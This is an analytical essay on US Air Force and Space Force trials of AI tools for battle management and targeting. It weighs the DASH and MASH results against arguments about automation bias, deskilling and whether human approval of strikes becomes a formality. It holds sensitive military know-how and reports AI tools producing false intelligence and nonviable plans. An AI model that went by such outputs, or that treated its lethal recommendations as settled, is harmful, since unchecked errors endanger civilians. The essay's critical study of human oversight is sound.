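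Small services also change how the Air Force buys software. Finney, then commander of the Las Vegas battle lab that hosts the trials, wants the Air Force to specify exactly what it needs instead of waiting for vendors to guess. If a better program for one function becomes available, the Air Force can replace the old one without changing the rest. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have likewise recommended a modular battle management system with open standards and interfaces.

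But programs from different companies may store the same fact in different ways. One might list a tanker by its call sign and give its fuel in pounds, while another uses a tail number and minutes of flying time. The Air Force Research Laboratory therefore built an "orchestrator," software that passes data between the tools through a common programming interface. In the May 2026 trial, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, each simulation linked three services from different companies. The orchestrator carried their data, metadata (details about the data, such as when a sensor recorded it) and ontologies, which define how each program uses terms such as "aircraft" or "effect" so that the others can interpret its data.

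The government owns the orchestrator. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, quotes Kevin McFarland, a project manager at the laboratory, as saying the Air Force is therefore no longer locked into one vendor's closed system. A company that owned the orchestrator could make it expensive to connect a rival's tool.

The operator sees none of this. Henley (2026) explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* that the common architecture let the laboratory give her one interface, whichever vendor's program was running behind it. She learns one screen and finds the ranked options in the same place every time. The drawback is that operators learn from experience where a tool tends to go wrong, and a new tool behind the same screen may go wrong somewhere else. If a vendor's replacement for match effectors handles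 ships well but misjudges fuel, she should know on the first day that the software has changed.

### How an early error passes down the steps

The orchestrator can pass on a false statement as easily as a true one. Suppose a fuel truck pulls up near the farmhouse, and the first service mistakes it for a launcher and recommends destroying it. The second service ranks the aircraft and weapons for the strike, and the third adds a tanker and a jammer and works out the timing. Both may do this perfectly, and would then score perfectly if tested separately, even though the plan targets a fuel truck by mistake.

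The officer at the end might see five plans that use different aircraft and routes but all depend on the same mistaken identification, so choosing carefully among them doesn't help. An omission at the first step is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen will look wrong. If the first service never lists "keep following it," none of the later plans will include waiting.

Errors also compound from one step to the next. If each service is right nine times in ten when its input is right, and their errors are independent, all three are right 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If an officer reviews the output after every step and corrects half the errors, each step is right 95 percent of the time and the whole chain 86 percent. Errors are harder to catch if she reviews only the finished plan, because she has to work back from a refueling schedule to a doubtful identification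 two steps earlier.

Real errors probably won't be independent. Three services that draw on the same outdated position report may fail together, which makes failures somewhat rarer than the multiplication suggests but harder to catch, since the outputs will agree. The metadata could help if the final screen shows which sensor the identification came from, how old the image is and who confirmed it.

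Splitting the work among several tools makes it easier to check than using a single large program, because people can stop between steps and inspect the results. Whether they do depends on how the Air Force uses the tools. Ohlund wants the steps to flow together, and pausing after each one would lose some of the time the tools save.

### The machine as staff officer

Ohlund's main argument compares the software to a staff. He told Henley that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but, like any good staff officer, prepares the information and options for the general. He wants computers to do that preparation by going through every possible combination of air, sea, space and cyber action, so that the right commander gets the "highest quality menu of decisions" sooner.

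Commanders have long chosen from options written by their staff, and few people think they give up their judgment by doing so. Ohlund can reasonably ask why it should matter if software writes the options instead. The comparison answers the common objection that a person who only picks from a list isn't really deciding.

Whether a major or a machine draws up the options matters partly because the general can question the major. She can tell him that she left out a fourth option because the tanker crew had been awake for 20 hours, or that she included the second only to fill out the list. Some of the trial tools gave reasons for their rankings, which helps, but those reasons explain the options on the list and not necessarily why others are missing. The major is also accountable for her work and has usually learned what this general cares about.

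Having a machine generate the options also changes the battle manager's job. She used to write them herself, which taught her why some plans don't work, but now she reads the machine's list. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund calls the older arrangement "human in the loop" because the person helps create the decision. With a "human on the loop," the computer does all the recommending, triaging, prioritizing and sequencing, and the person makes some final decisions. Other writers often use "on the loop" for a machine that acts unless someone stops it, whereas Ohlund's version keeps the approval with a person.

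His colleagues say this frees people for the work that needs them. Zall wants the AI to do most of the computation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. This assumes that moral decisions can wait until the computation is finished, but the choice between the 6-minute bomb and the 15-minute one was a moral decision, and the software had already ranked them.

### Decision support for the air tasking cycle

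Georgetown researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would extend decision support from dynamic targeting to the 72-hour air tasking cycle, but they don't recommend the same degree of automation throughout.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are most hopeful about using software for allocation, the stage at which planners assign aircraft, crews and weapons to missions and put them in sequence. They compare it to the work of FedEx, UPS and Amazon, whose algorithms schedule enormous numbers of deliveries every day. They expect software to draft an allocation in minutes. With human review and revision, the stage might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

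To see what the algorithm adds, suppose a commander values destroying the launcher at 10 points and a radar at 6. Aircraft A has a 90 percent chance of destroying the launcher and an 80 percent chance of destroying the radar. Aircraft B's chances are 80 percent against the launcher and 20 percent against the radar.

| Assignment | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A to the launcher, B to the radar | 9.0 + 1.2 = 10.2 |
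| B to the launcher, A to the radar | 8.0 + 4.8 = 12.8 |

A planner who gives the most important target the best aircraft ends up with the worse plan. With hundreds of targets, software will find many such exchanges that people miss. But the answer also depends on the 6 points. If the commander valued the radar at less than about 1.7, sending A to the launcher would be the better plan. The algorithm can't determine what the radar is worth, so the quality of its answer depends on how carefully someone set those numbers.

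The delivery comparison has limits, because a parcel company knows its customers' addresses and its vans aren't attacked on the way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco allow for this in weaponeering, the stage where planners decide what weapon a target needs and how to deliver it. They doubt that AI can do this reliably and would leave it to experienced people, with software gathering the facts about available weapons, crews and fuel.

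They also argue that software would make target planning more flexible. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the day's flying starts, and adding a target after that upsets the plans for many others. Software could work through the changes quickly and present the options. A single shared database would also reduce the risk that staff move a building from the target list to the no-strike list and another headquarters, still using yesterday's spreadsheet, bombs it.

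The full tool they propose doesn't exist yet, so the hours saved are estimates. Under their proposal, people would concentrate on overseeing and reviewing the plan. In their other case, ammunition supply, they say a staff could use the time saved to respond faster or to examine more alternatives. An air operations center would face the same choice.

### Kendall's stronger claim

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would go further. At a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026, he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, people should "let the AI do it," but that they have to be confident that it is better (Military Times, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026).

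His first reason is that armed people get frightened and tired, and their emotions put others at risk. He said many Americans would rather have a robot stop them in traffic than a police officer, because someone can program the robot never to shoot, or to shoot only if a certain event occurs. He also said he had flown in an F-16 under AI control and judged the AI at least as good as the Air Force's best pilots at the maneuvers it performed.

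Kendall sets demanding conditions. The machine must outperform a person at their best, so beating an exhausted officer is not enough. The Air Force must verify that the tool does exactly what its designers intended, and operators need a lot of practice with it. He would also use intensive simulation to see whether operators' interventions were necessary.

If "better" has a clear measure, his argument is persuasive. An officer who overrules a more accurate machine will, on average, make more mistakes, and mistakes in this work kill people. His example of a rifleman facing pop-up targets has such a measure, because the range staff know which targets are hostile. The F-16 example has one too, because the aircraft had to stay above a minimum altitude and outmaneuver another aircraft.

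Testers can score how well a machine identifies targets, because investigators may later establish whether a truck was a launcher. Decisions about whom to kill often can't be scored in the same way, because two careful officers with the same facts may disagree about whether destroying the truck justified the risk to a nearby farmhouse. A test could show that a machine agrees with experienced officers more consistently than they agree with one another, but this wouldn't show that its decisions are right.

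Comparing the machine only with an unaided officer is also incomplete, because in Colonel O'Callaghan's test, people with AI cues did better than either people or AI alone. A machine that beats an unaided officer might still do worse than an officer who uses it. To justify letting the machine work alone, a test would have to show that the officer's involvement does not improve the results, which could happen if, for instance, she rejects good recommendations more often than bad ones.

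Kendall therefore keeps people involved for as long as they improve the result. Finney, by contrast, told SIGNAL Media that the human will "always" be the final decision-maker, and Ohlund's menu goes to a commander because he has the authority to choose from it. The commander keeps that authority even when a machine gets a higher score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco value people more for their skills as experienced weaponeers and reviewers of plans than for their authority, though they also want human judgment preserved.

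Even with Kendall's robot, people exercise a good deal of judgment, but they do so earlier. Someone decides in advance whether the robot may ever shoot and, if so, which event allows it to. If the launcher followed his approach, officers and lawyers would decide beforehand how much risk a strike may pose to a farmhouse, and they would have time to argue about it. Ohlund's commander would have only minutes to decide on the night of the strike, but could notice that someone had just switched on a light in the house.

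## The case that faster analysis weakens human judgment

Supporters of these tools rely on a person at the end of the process to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Critics argue that the tools weaken that ability, even if the person keeps the authority to reject a recommendation. They made this case to Congress on September 16, 2026, at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a bipartisan hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

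The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Two of their organizations had published demands in June. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and governments to stop providing AI for the kill chain altogether. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium until certain conditions hold, including that systems do not run at a speed or scale beyond their users' cognitive capacities and that people can explain and trace the output. Chapa (2026) takes a milder position. He thinks AI could help commanders make sense of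 their sensor data, but that careless use can make them overconfident.

These demands differ partly because critics make four separate arguments. A critic who thinks summaries hide too much might accept a better display, while one who thinks approval has become a formality may want the tools withdrawn.

### Information the operator never sees

A summary is useful because it leaves things out. Suppose the truck on the coast road stops at three farms, and the driver unreels a hose at each. An analyst who watched for 40 minutes would know it was a fuel truck. The detector processes a single frame, and the officer choosing a weapon receives only its output, "launcher, 90 percent." A real launcher would have given her the same line, so she can't tell the two apart however carefully she reads it.

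An analyst may not know that the software has left out anything worth looking for. Long before the operation, engineers decide what it keeps, with a particular purpose in mind. A team building a launcher detector won't design it to report laundry hanging behind a farmhouse, though that may be the best sign that a family lives there.

Software that writes text can also add false information. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations into two alleged failures. In one, US forces reportedly called off an interdiction after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence containing false information generated by AI. The senators' material doesn't establish that this happened, but the allegation illustrates the worry, because a false sentence in a finished report looks just like the true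 ones around it.

Officers have never worked from raw data, though. A general who approves a strike hears a short briefing from a major, whose information comes from analysts who watched some of the video. Tired people also leave things out, and they usually keep no record of what they omitted. A tool can at least link each label to its image. Without software, nobody would look at most of the imagery. Retired General Joseph Votel gave Task & Purpose much the same reason for favoring AI in target selection.

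That answer works less well for targets the detector missed, because they have no label to click on. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff argue for faster targeting but accept that analysts can find such targets only by spot-checking sensor data without AI cues.

Spot checks catch large failures better than small ones. In the earlier example, the looser threshold left 9,882 objects unflagged, two of them launchers. An analyst who checked 500 of these at random would spend more than four hours and have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one launcher. If a new sensor angle had cut the hit rate to 25 percent, 15 launchers would be among the unflagged objects, and the same check would give her a 54 percent chance of finding at least one. If she repeated the check over a few evenings, she would probably notice that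 something was badly wrong.

Testers could find out whether the discarded information matters by giving one group of officers the summaries and another the underlying imagery for the same cases. In some cases, the right decision should depend on a detail that the summary omits. If both groups decide equally well, this argument fails. If the group with the imagery does better, testers would still need to find out whether officers who have a link to the image open it when they have two minutes left.

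### Starting from the machine's answer

An officer without a recommendation has to ask what to do about a launcher. Once a plan is on her screen, she is more likely to ask whether anything is wrong with it. That question is easier to answer, and any acceptable plan will pass, even if waiting would have been better. Psychologists call the underlying effect anchoring, meaning that people's own answers shift toward the first one they see.

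Checking the plan thoroughly may not be possible. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered a computer that decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The person can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, so she can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But if her employer installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail when they disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." An officer facing the 1,080 combinations in the earlier example can confirm that the top-ranked aircraft has enough fuel, but not that it is better than the other 1,079 choices.

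Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that developers optimize many large language models for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to the output. This concern applies more to a chatbot that drafts plans than to a program that ranks aircraft by flying time. The article also argues that current tests reveal little about anchoring and over-reliance in hurried, hierarchical settings such as military operations.

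Testing a recommendation is harder than testing a label. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College publication, explains that asking whether an AI model is reliable works reasonably well when the model classifies objects but is less useful when it recommends actions under uncertainty. A recommended strike might be workable and still keep an officer from thinking of a better option.

But people also anchor on their first ideas without software. Sergeant Mucheberger always thought first of the RC-135, and a ranked list might have shown him a satellite. Checking is also easier than inventing for some of the work. A person may need an hour to find a tanker, a route and a jammer that fit together, but may need only a minute to confirm that they do.

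Busy operators do not always defer to a computer. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that people let a computer assign most of the work when their load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. She also describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. So requiring an officer to form her own view before seeing the computer's recommendation could protect her judgment but still produce a worse result when she is busy.

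A fair test would randomly assign officers to record their choice either before or after seeing the tool's recommendation, using cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong. If officers who see the recommendation first do no worse when the tool is wrong, critics are mistaken about the harm from anchoring. If they do worse, testers can weigh that loss against any gain when the tool is right. Experiments on automation bias have used related designs.

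### The skill to correct the machine

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from cockpits. Her central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation. But operators who spend their ordinary shifts watching the system get little practice running it.

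A battle manager who follows a computer's advice loses, among other things, long-term knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Following advice gives them no practice at this. Bainbridge reported a concern that the operators of her day were still relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. Today's battle managers have built plans themselves, but an officer who joins in 2030 might never have built one.

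The officer can also lose her grasp of the current situation within a single shift. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An officer who has spent two hours approving finished plans may not know which tanker is low on fuel or which crew has already diverted twice. If the software fails, she has to find these things out before she can plan anything, while the launcher keeps moving.

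*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies seen in the control rooms of 1983 had persisted.

Some of the most direct recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate was 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. But the drop is consistent with the harm that Xu and colleagues measured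 when they took the restrained AI away from their video annotators.

Losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Few people would ask an officer to keep practicing fuel calculations so that she can check a computer's. Unaided experts also make many mistakes, as the Polish doctors did before they had AI. Automation also helps most when people are busiest. In one pair of experiments that Bainbridge describes, manual control worked better for a single simple task, but an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator, which is more like an air operations center in a major war.

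Practice can also preserve skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual work in each shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. She added that, ironically, the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. An air force that takes this advice has to practice during some of the hours its tools save.

Measuring skill loss mainly takes time. Every few months for a year or longer, testers could have the same officers plan new cases without the tool and compare them with colleagues who still do some of their planning by hand. They should also check whether the officers who do best without the tool are the ones who catch its mistakes. If they aren't, some of the lost skill may not have helped protect people.

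### Routine performance and performance when automation fails

Human-factors researchers have measured part of what Bainbridge described. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task the machine took over. More automation improved routine performance, but it reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action, which is the difference between a cue and a recommendation.

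Suppose an officer working alone chooses correctly in 80 percent of cases. With a tool, she chooses correctly 95 percent of the time when its recommendation is right, but only 45 percent when it is wrong.

| How often the tool is right | Officer with the tool | Officer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 58% | 80% |

By this measure, the tool is worth having if it is right more than 70 percent of the time, even though it makes her much worse at handling its failures. The trade-off alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a tool. But she often can't tell which row of the table she is in. General Simpson's target recognizer belonged in the bottom row, despite its high confidence. The averages also treat all errors alike, though bombing a farmhouse is worse than sending the second-best aircraft.

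Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no evidence of it among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Professionals with years of experience and several sources of information may recover from such failures better than volunteers doing a simple task, but researchers can show this only by making the automation fail. To settle the question for targeting, they would need to test trained battle managers, vary how much the software does, and include failures the managers have no reason to expect.

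### Approval as a formality

A signature shows who approved a strike, but not what the officer knew, whether she had time to learn more, or whether she could have refused without trouble. Critics argue that officers can end up with less knowledge, less time and less freedom to refuse, yet still sign. The officer would then be blamed for a decision that software had made in practice, which is why Human Rights Watch wants states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated."

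The volume of targets makes this plausible. Lowrance and colleagues expect thousands a day in a major war. If ten officers each spent a 12-hour shift only approving targets, they would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each of 3,000 targets.

More careful human checking also has drawbacks. If the software flags 1,000 objects at once and ten analysts spend 30 seconds on each, they need 50 minutes to finish. In the earlier example, the launcher left the staff only three minutes to spare, enough to review just 60 of the objects. A launcher at the back of that queue will probably fire its missile and leave, and the deaths it causes matter too. Lowrance and colleagues also point out that analysts tire and make mistakes under the stress of combat, so longer reviews aren't always better.

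Their solution is a controller that uses the AI's confidence at each stage and the commander's tolerance for risk to decide which steps a person needs to check. A confident detection could move on without an analyst looking at it again. They consider this shortcut safer because a person would still have to authorize every strike. But the officer who authorizes the strike may assume that an analyst has already confirmed the truck's identity. Each safeguard would then depend on the other, and possibly nobody would have looked at the truck. The controller also relies on confidence scores, which were badly wrong in Simpson's example.

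It can also be hard to establish responsibility after a strike. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, reports that the Pentagon, when asked about reportedly AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If it cannot, investigators would struggle to tell whether an officer had misjudged the evidence or trusted a faulty output.

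Defenders answer that targeting is still a command process. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* stresses that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. Army doctrine makes the commander the final approval authority, and that responsibility does not pass to a machine. General Deptula, in Task & Purpose, similarly distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

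Doctrine establishes who must answer for a strike, and an officer's approval can still be meaningful when it relies on other people's work. But doctrine describes what officers are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. A tool meant to support the kill chain can end up controlling it if officers stop rejecting its recommendations, even if neither the software nor the doctrine changes.

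The Air Force could test whether officers still judge the plans they approve by slipping flawed plans into exercises without warning and counting how many the officers stop. Counting refusals in normal use won't show this, because officers using an excellent tool should rarely refuse. The Air Force could also pick past approvals at random and ask an investigator to work out from the logs what the officer saw, how long she looked, and which parts came from AI. If officers stop most of the flawed plans and the logs show why, their approval is more than a formality.

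## What the air targeting trials measured

The importance of an officer's check depends partly on how often the software is wrong. The best public evidence on the software's error rate comes from six trials the Air Force ran in and around Las Vegas between April 2025 and July 2026. Supporters cite these trials as evidence that AI gives battle managers better options as well as faster ones.

The trials provide strong evidence that the software speeds up analysis. Their evidence on quality is weaker than the best-known figures suggest, because nearly all the published scores are for software working alone. None of those scores shows whether officers who used the software made better final choices.

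Much of the information comes from Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing. Reporters have also interviewed the officers in charge, and DefenseScoop watched part of one trial.

### The six trials

| Trial | Task | People and software teams | Comparison | Main published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Perceive actionable entity | US and Canadian battle managers; five teams | Crews without tools, then with them | Decision time down seven-fold; three times as many valid solutions; errors "on par" |
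| Experiment 3, June 2025 | Dynamic targeting | Targeting teams; one Maven application | Operators' own options beside the AI's | None |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | Match effectors | US battle managers; seven teams | Crews without tools against crews with them | Options in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many; accuracy "on par" |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate battle courses of action | US, Canadian and British operators; seven teams | People's plans against the software's | People 48% valid in about 19 minutes; best tool 97% valid |
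| MASH, May 2026 | All three functions in sequence | Air Force and Space Force operators; seven teams | Work without the tools, then with them a week later | One captain's estimate: five or six taskings in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions; generate courses of action | Mixed crew led by a Space Force officer | Baseline runs with and without vendors' tools | None |

Five of the trials had much the same format. In each, developers spent two weeks writing software for one or more decision functions, the bounded steps into which the Air Force divides battle management. Battle managers tried the software in simulated combat and told the developers what to fix.

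In DASH 1, crews first worked through a scenario with only their existing tools and training, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team at the time, said the human-machine teams' average decision time fell seven-fold. He also said the software answered more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error." According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, these solutions ranged from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes.

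If Cannon meant that the error *rate* was on par, the number of errors still went up. Suppose an unaided crew produces ten solutions and eight are valid. At the same error rate, software that produces three times as many valid solutions will produce 24 valid ones and six wrong ones, so someone has to catch six mistakes instead of two.

Experiment 3 tested an application already developed under the Maven Smart System. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*, describes dynamic targeting teams who worked out their own courses of action without relying on the tool, so observers could compare these with the AI's. This is a good way to find out whether the AI's answers are better, because operators who haven't seen them can't anchor on them. Captain Abby Brown, the lead planner, said her team scaled the scenario to focus less on quantity and more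 on the accuracy of the recommendations.

The Air Force published no scores. Henley reports only that the differences between the operators and the software highlighted the "complementary strengths" of human judgment, such as intuition and experience. That could mean operators spotted things the software missed, or merely that the two disagreed. The squadron planned a full after-action report for senior commanders, who may therefore know more than the public does.

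The DASH announced in September 2026 was a separate event from MASH, although both involved the same squadron, Space Force operators and tools from several companies. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026) is dated September 8, but a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) places the trial in July. Henley took the photo on July 23, ten weeks after she photographed MASH.

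The September announcement also mentioned workload, but neither Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* nor ExecutiveGov's account gives a workload score, with or without the tools. Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who led the laboratory's part in the trial, as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources." ExecutiveGov mentions "workload data," but connects it mainly to another of Frost's findings, that air and space battle managers face the same mental challenges. The researchers may well have measured a reduction in workload, but they have not published its size.

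### Two accounts of DASH 2

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), released that September, described the accuracy of the software in DASH 2 as "on par with human performance." Days later, however, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable." Claude was the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trial, so he had no obvious reason to play down its results.

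In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said, for example, that the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without considering that the sky was cloudy. Such a weapon homes in on heat, which cloud can hide. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle rather than blatant. A mismatch like the infrared one is harder to catch because the officer has to know how the weapon works and also think about the weather.

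Captain Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a particular message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force could organize its data better.

The two accounts can both be true. The release compared the software with people, while Claude described only the software. If three in ten options from both the people and the software had something wrong with them, the software would be as accurate as the people, yet many of its options would not be viable. The Pentagon has not published the people's error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether human accuracy was a high or low standard.

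The only validity percentages from DASH 2 concern a single vendor. Colonel Ohlund said about 70 percent of its recommendations were valid, and that one fix to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The second figure is a projection, and developers would need to test the fix on new problems to see whether it works in general, because it is easy to write a rule that corrects known mistakes.

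An equal error rate also has different consequences at this volume. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, each problem would come with about 90 faulty options. An officer will probably look at only the first few, so the most useful figure would be the share of top-ranked options that were valid. Nobody has published that figure. The faulty options may have been at the bottom of the list, where they did no harm, or a bad infrared match may have ranked first because its aircraft was closest.

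The speed figures for DASH 2 also vary a good deal. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributes a slightly different time to Claude than the one he gave elsewhere.

| Account | People alone | Software | Speed-up | Increase in options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | Not given | Not given | 16 times | 30 times |
| U.S. Department of War | Not given | Under 10 seconds | Not given | 30 times |
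| Claude, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 96 times | Not given |
| Claude, in The War Zone | 16 minutes for 3 options | 8 seconds for 10 options | 120 times | 3.3 times |

Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that people took 5.3 minutes per option and the software 0.8 seconds, which makes the software 400 times faster. The arithmetic is correct, but an officer who needs one good option gains little from getting the tenth one quickly.

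Some of the variation probably comes from people timing different things. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. The official task was to match weapons to targets, but Claude also spoke of courses of action, so he may have been counting fuller plans. Or he may have been describing a single case while Ohlund gave an average.

The time until someone makes a decision is what matters in an operation. Suppose the software takes eight seconds and an officer spends two minutes checking its answer. The whole process takes 128 seconds, about one-eighth of the original 16 minutes. That is close to the seven-fold drop Cannon reported for human-machine teams in DASH 1. Making the software eight times faster again would save only seven more seconds, because the officer's check takes up nearly all the remaining time.

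### 97 percent against 48 percent

DASH 3 produced the results most favorable to the software. The operators had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid." The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's courses of action met that standard.

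At least one program wrote plans for difficult and varied problems far faster than people did. Its plans nearly always passed review, while theirs passed about half the time. Selection and small samples could exaggerate the program's advantage, but they probably don't explain most of it.

The top-scoring tool's result may be partly luck. Suppose all seven teams had built equally good tools that were right 85 percent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. The top-scoring tool would still score about 93 percent on average, with nearly a three in ten chance of scoring 97 percent or more. Such luck could hardly raise a tool's score from 48 to 97 percent, however. The top score is worth knowing because an air force can choose to buy that tool. The air force should then test it on new problems, where part of its lead may disappear.

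The Air Force has not said how many plans the judges scored, but even a small sample could be enough to distinguish the best tool's results from the people's. If the tool's 97 percent was 29 plans out of 30, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 83 to 99 percent. If the people's 48 percent was 12 out of 25, their interval would run from about 30 to 67 percent and would not overlap with the tool's.

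These intervals assume that each plan is an independent test, which is doubtful when software writes many versions of the same plan. A tool that wrote 50 valid plans for each of 19 problems and 30 invalid plans for a twentieth would score 97 percent but leave one commander with no usable plan. The Air Force has not published the share of problems that received at least one valid plan, which would be just as informative.

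The comparison with people is the more serious difficulty. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said his team had deliberately taken the operators "outside of their comfort zone." Most had trained for air operations, yet they had an hour to solve problems that also involved space, ships and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers replaced the classified networks and data the operators knew with unclassified approximations so that private companies could take part. They also intentionally put the operators under heavy time pressure.

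Before the trial, people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and tables showing how likely each missile or jammer was to work. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best software retained all of it.

The 48 percent measures how these operators did on unfamiliar problems, under stress, with data they had only just read, so it doesn't show how often trained battle managers produce valid plans in their usual work. Supporters can answer that officers would also face unfamiliar problems in a major war, and that help is most valuable with such problems. That seems right, but it justifies using the software for those problems, not for every routine strike.

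Ohlund said the company behind the best tool had "normalized all the data," corrected the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Vendors in DASH 2 had struggled to combine data from different sources, so part of the winning score may reflect good data preparation rather than a better planning algorithm. The Air Force's figure of less than a minute presumably leaves out the hours people spent on this work. During a war, the data would keep changing, and people would have to keep preparing it.

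The trials counted a plan as "valid" if an expert judged it workable and tactically sensible. Two plans to strike the launcher could both be valid even though one puts the family in the farmhouse at much greater risk. A score of 97 percent therefore doesn't mean that the tool found the best plan 97 percent of the time. Lieutenant Nguyen's remark that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" is consistent with that score, because a valid plan can still need work.

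Weather is a particular gap in the trials. After DASH 2, Claude expected developers to build in factors such as cloud, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully represent weather. People added it by hand through "white carding", in which an organizer would announce, for example, that an airfield had closed or that bad weather had caused a delay. This tests whether a plan can adapt to a closed runway, but not necessarily whether the software accounts for the fact that cloud can defeat an infrared weapon.

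Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output of the kind that large language models sometimes produce. That is reassuring about invented weapons or bases, but less so about Claude's example, in which the weapon was real and only the conditions were wrong. We can't conclude from the 97 percent figure that developers had solved the problem Claude found.

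Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that none could replace human planners on its own.

### The machine's score and the team's score

The Air Force calls these events trials of human-machine teaming, but most of the accuracy figures are for machines.

| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
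| DASH 1 | Not published | More than twice as many problems answered; errors on par | Decisions seven times faster; accuracy not published |
| DASH 2 | Error rate not published | Accuracy on par | Accuracy not published |
| DASH 3 | 48% valid | Best tool 97% valid | Accuracy not published |
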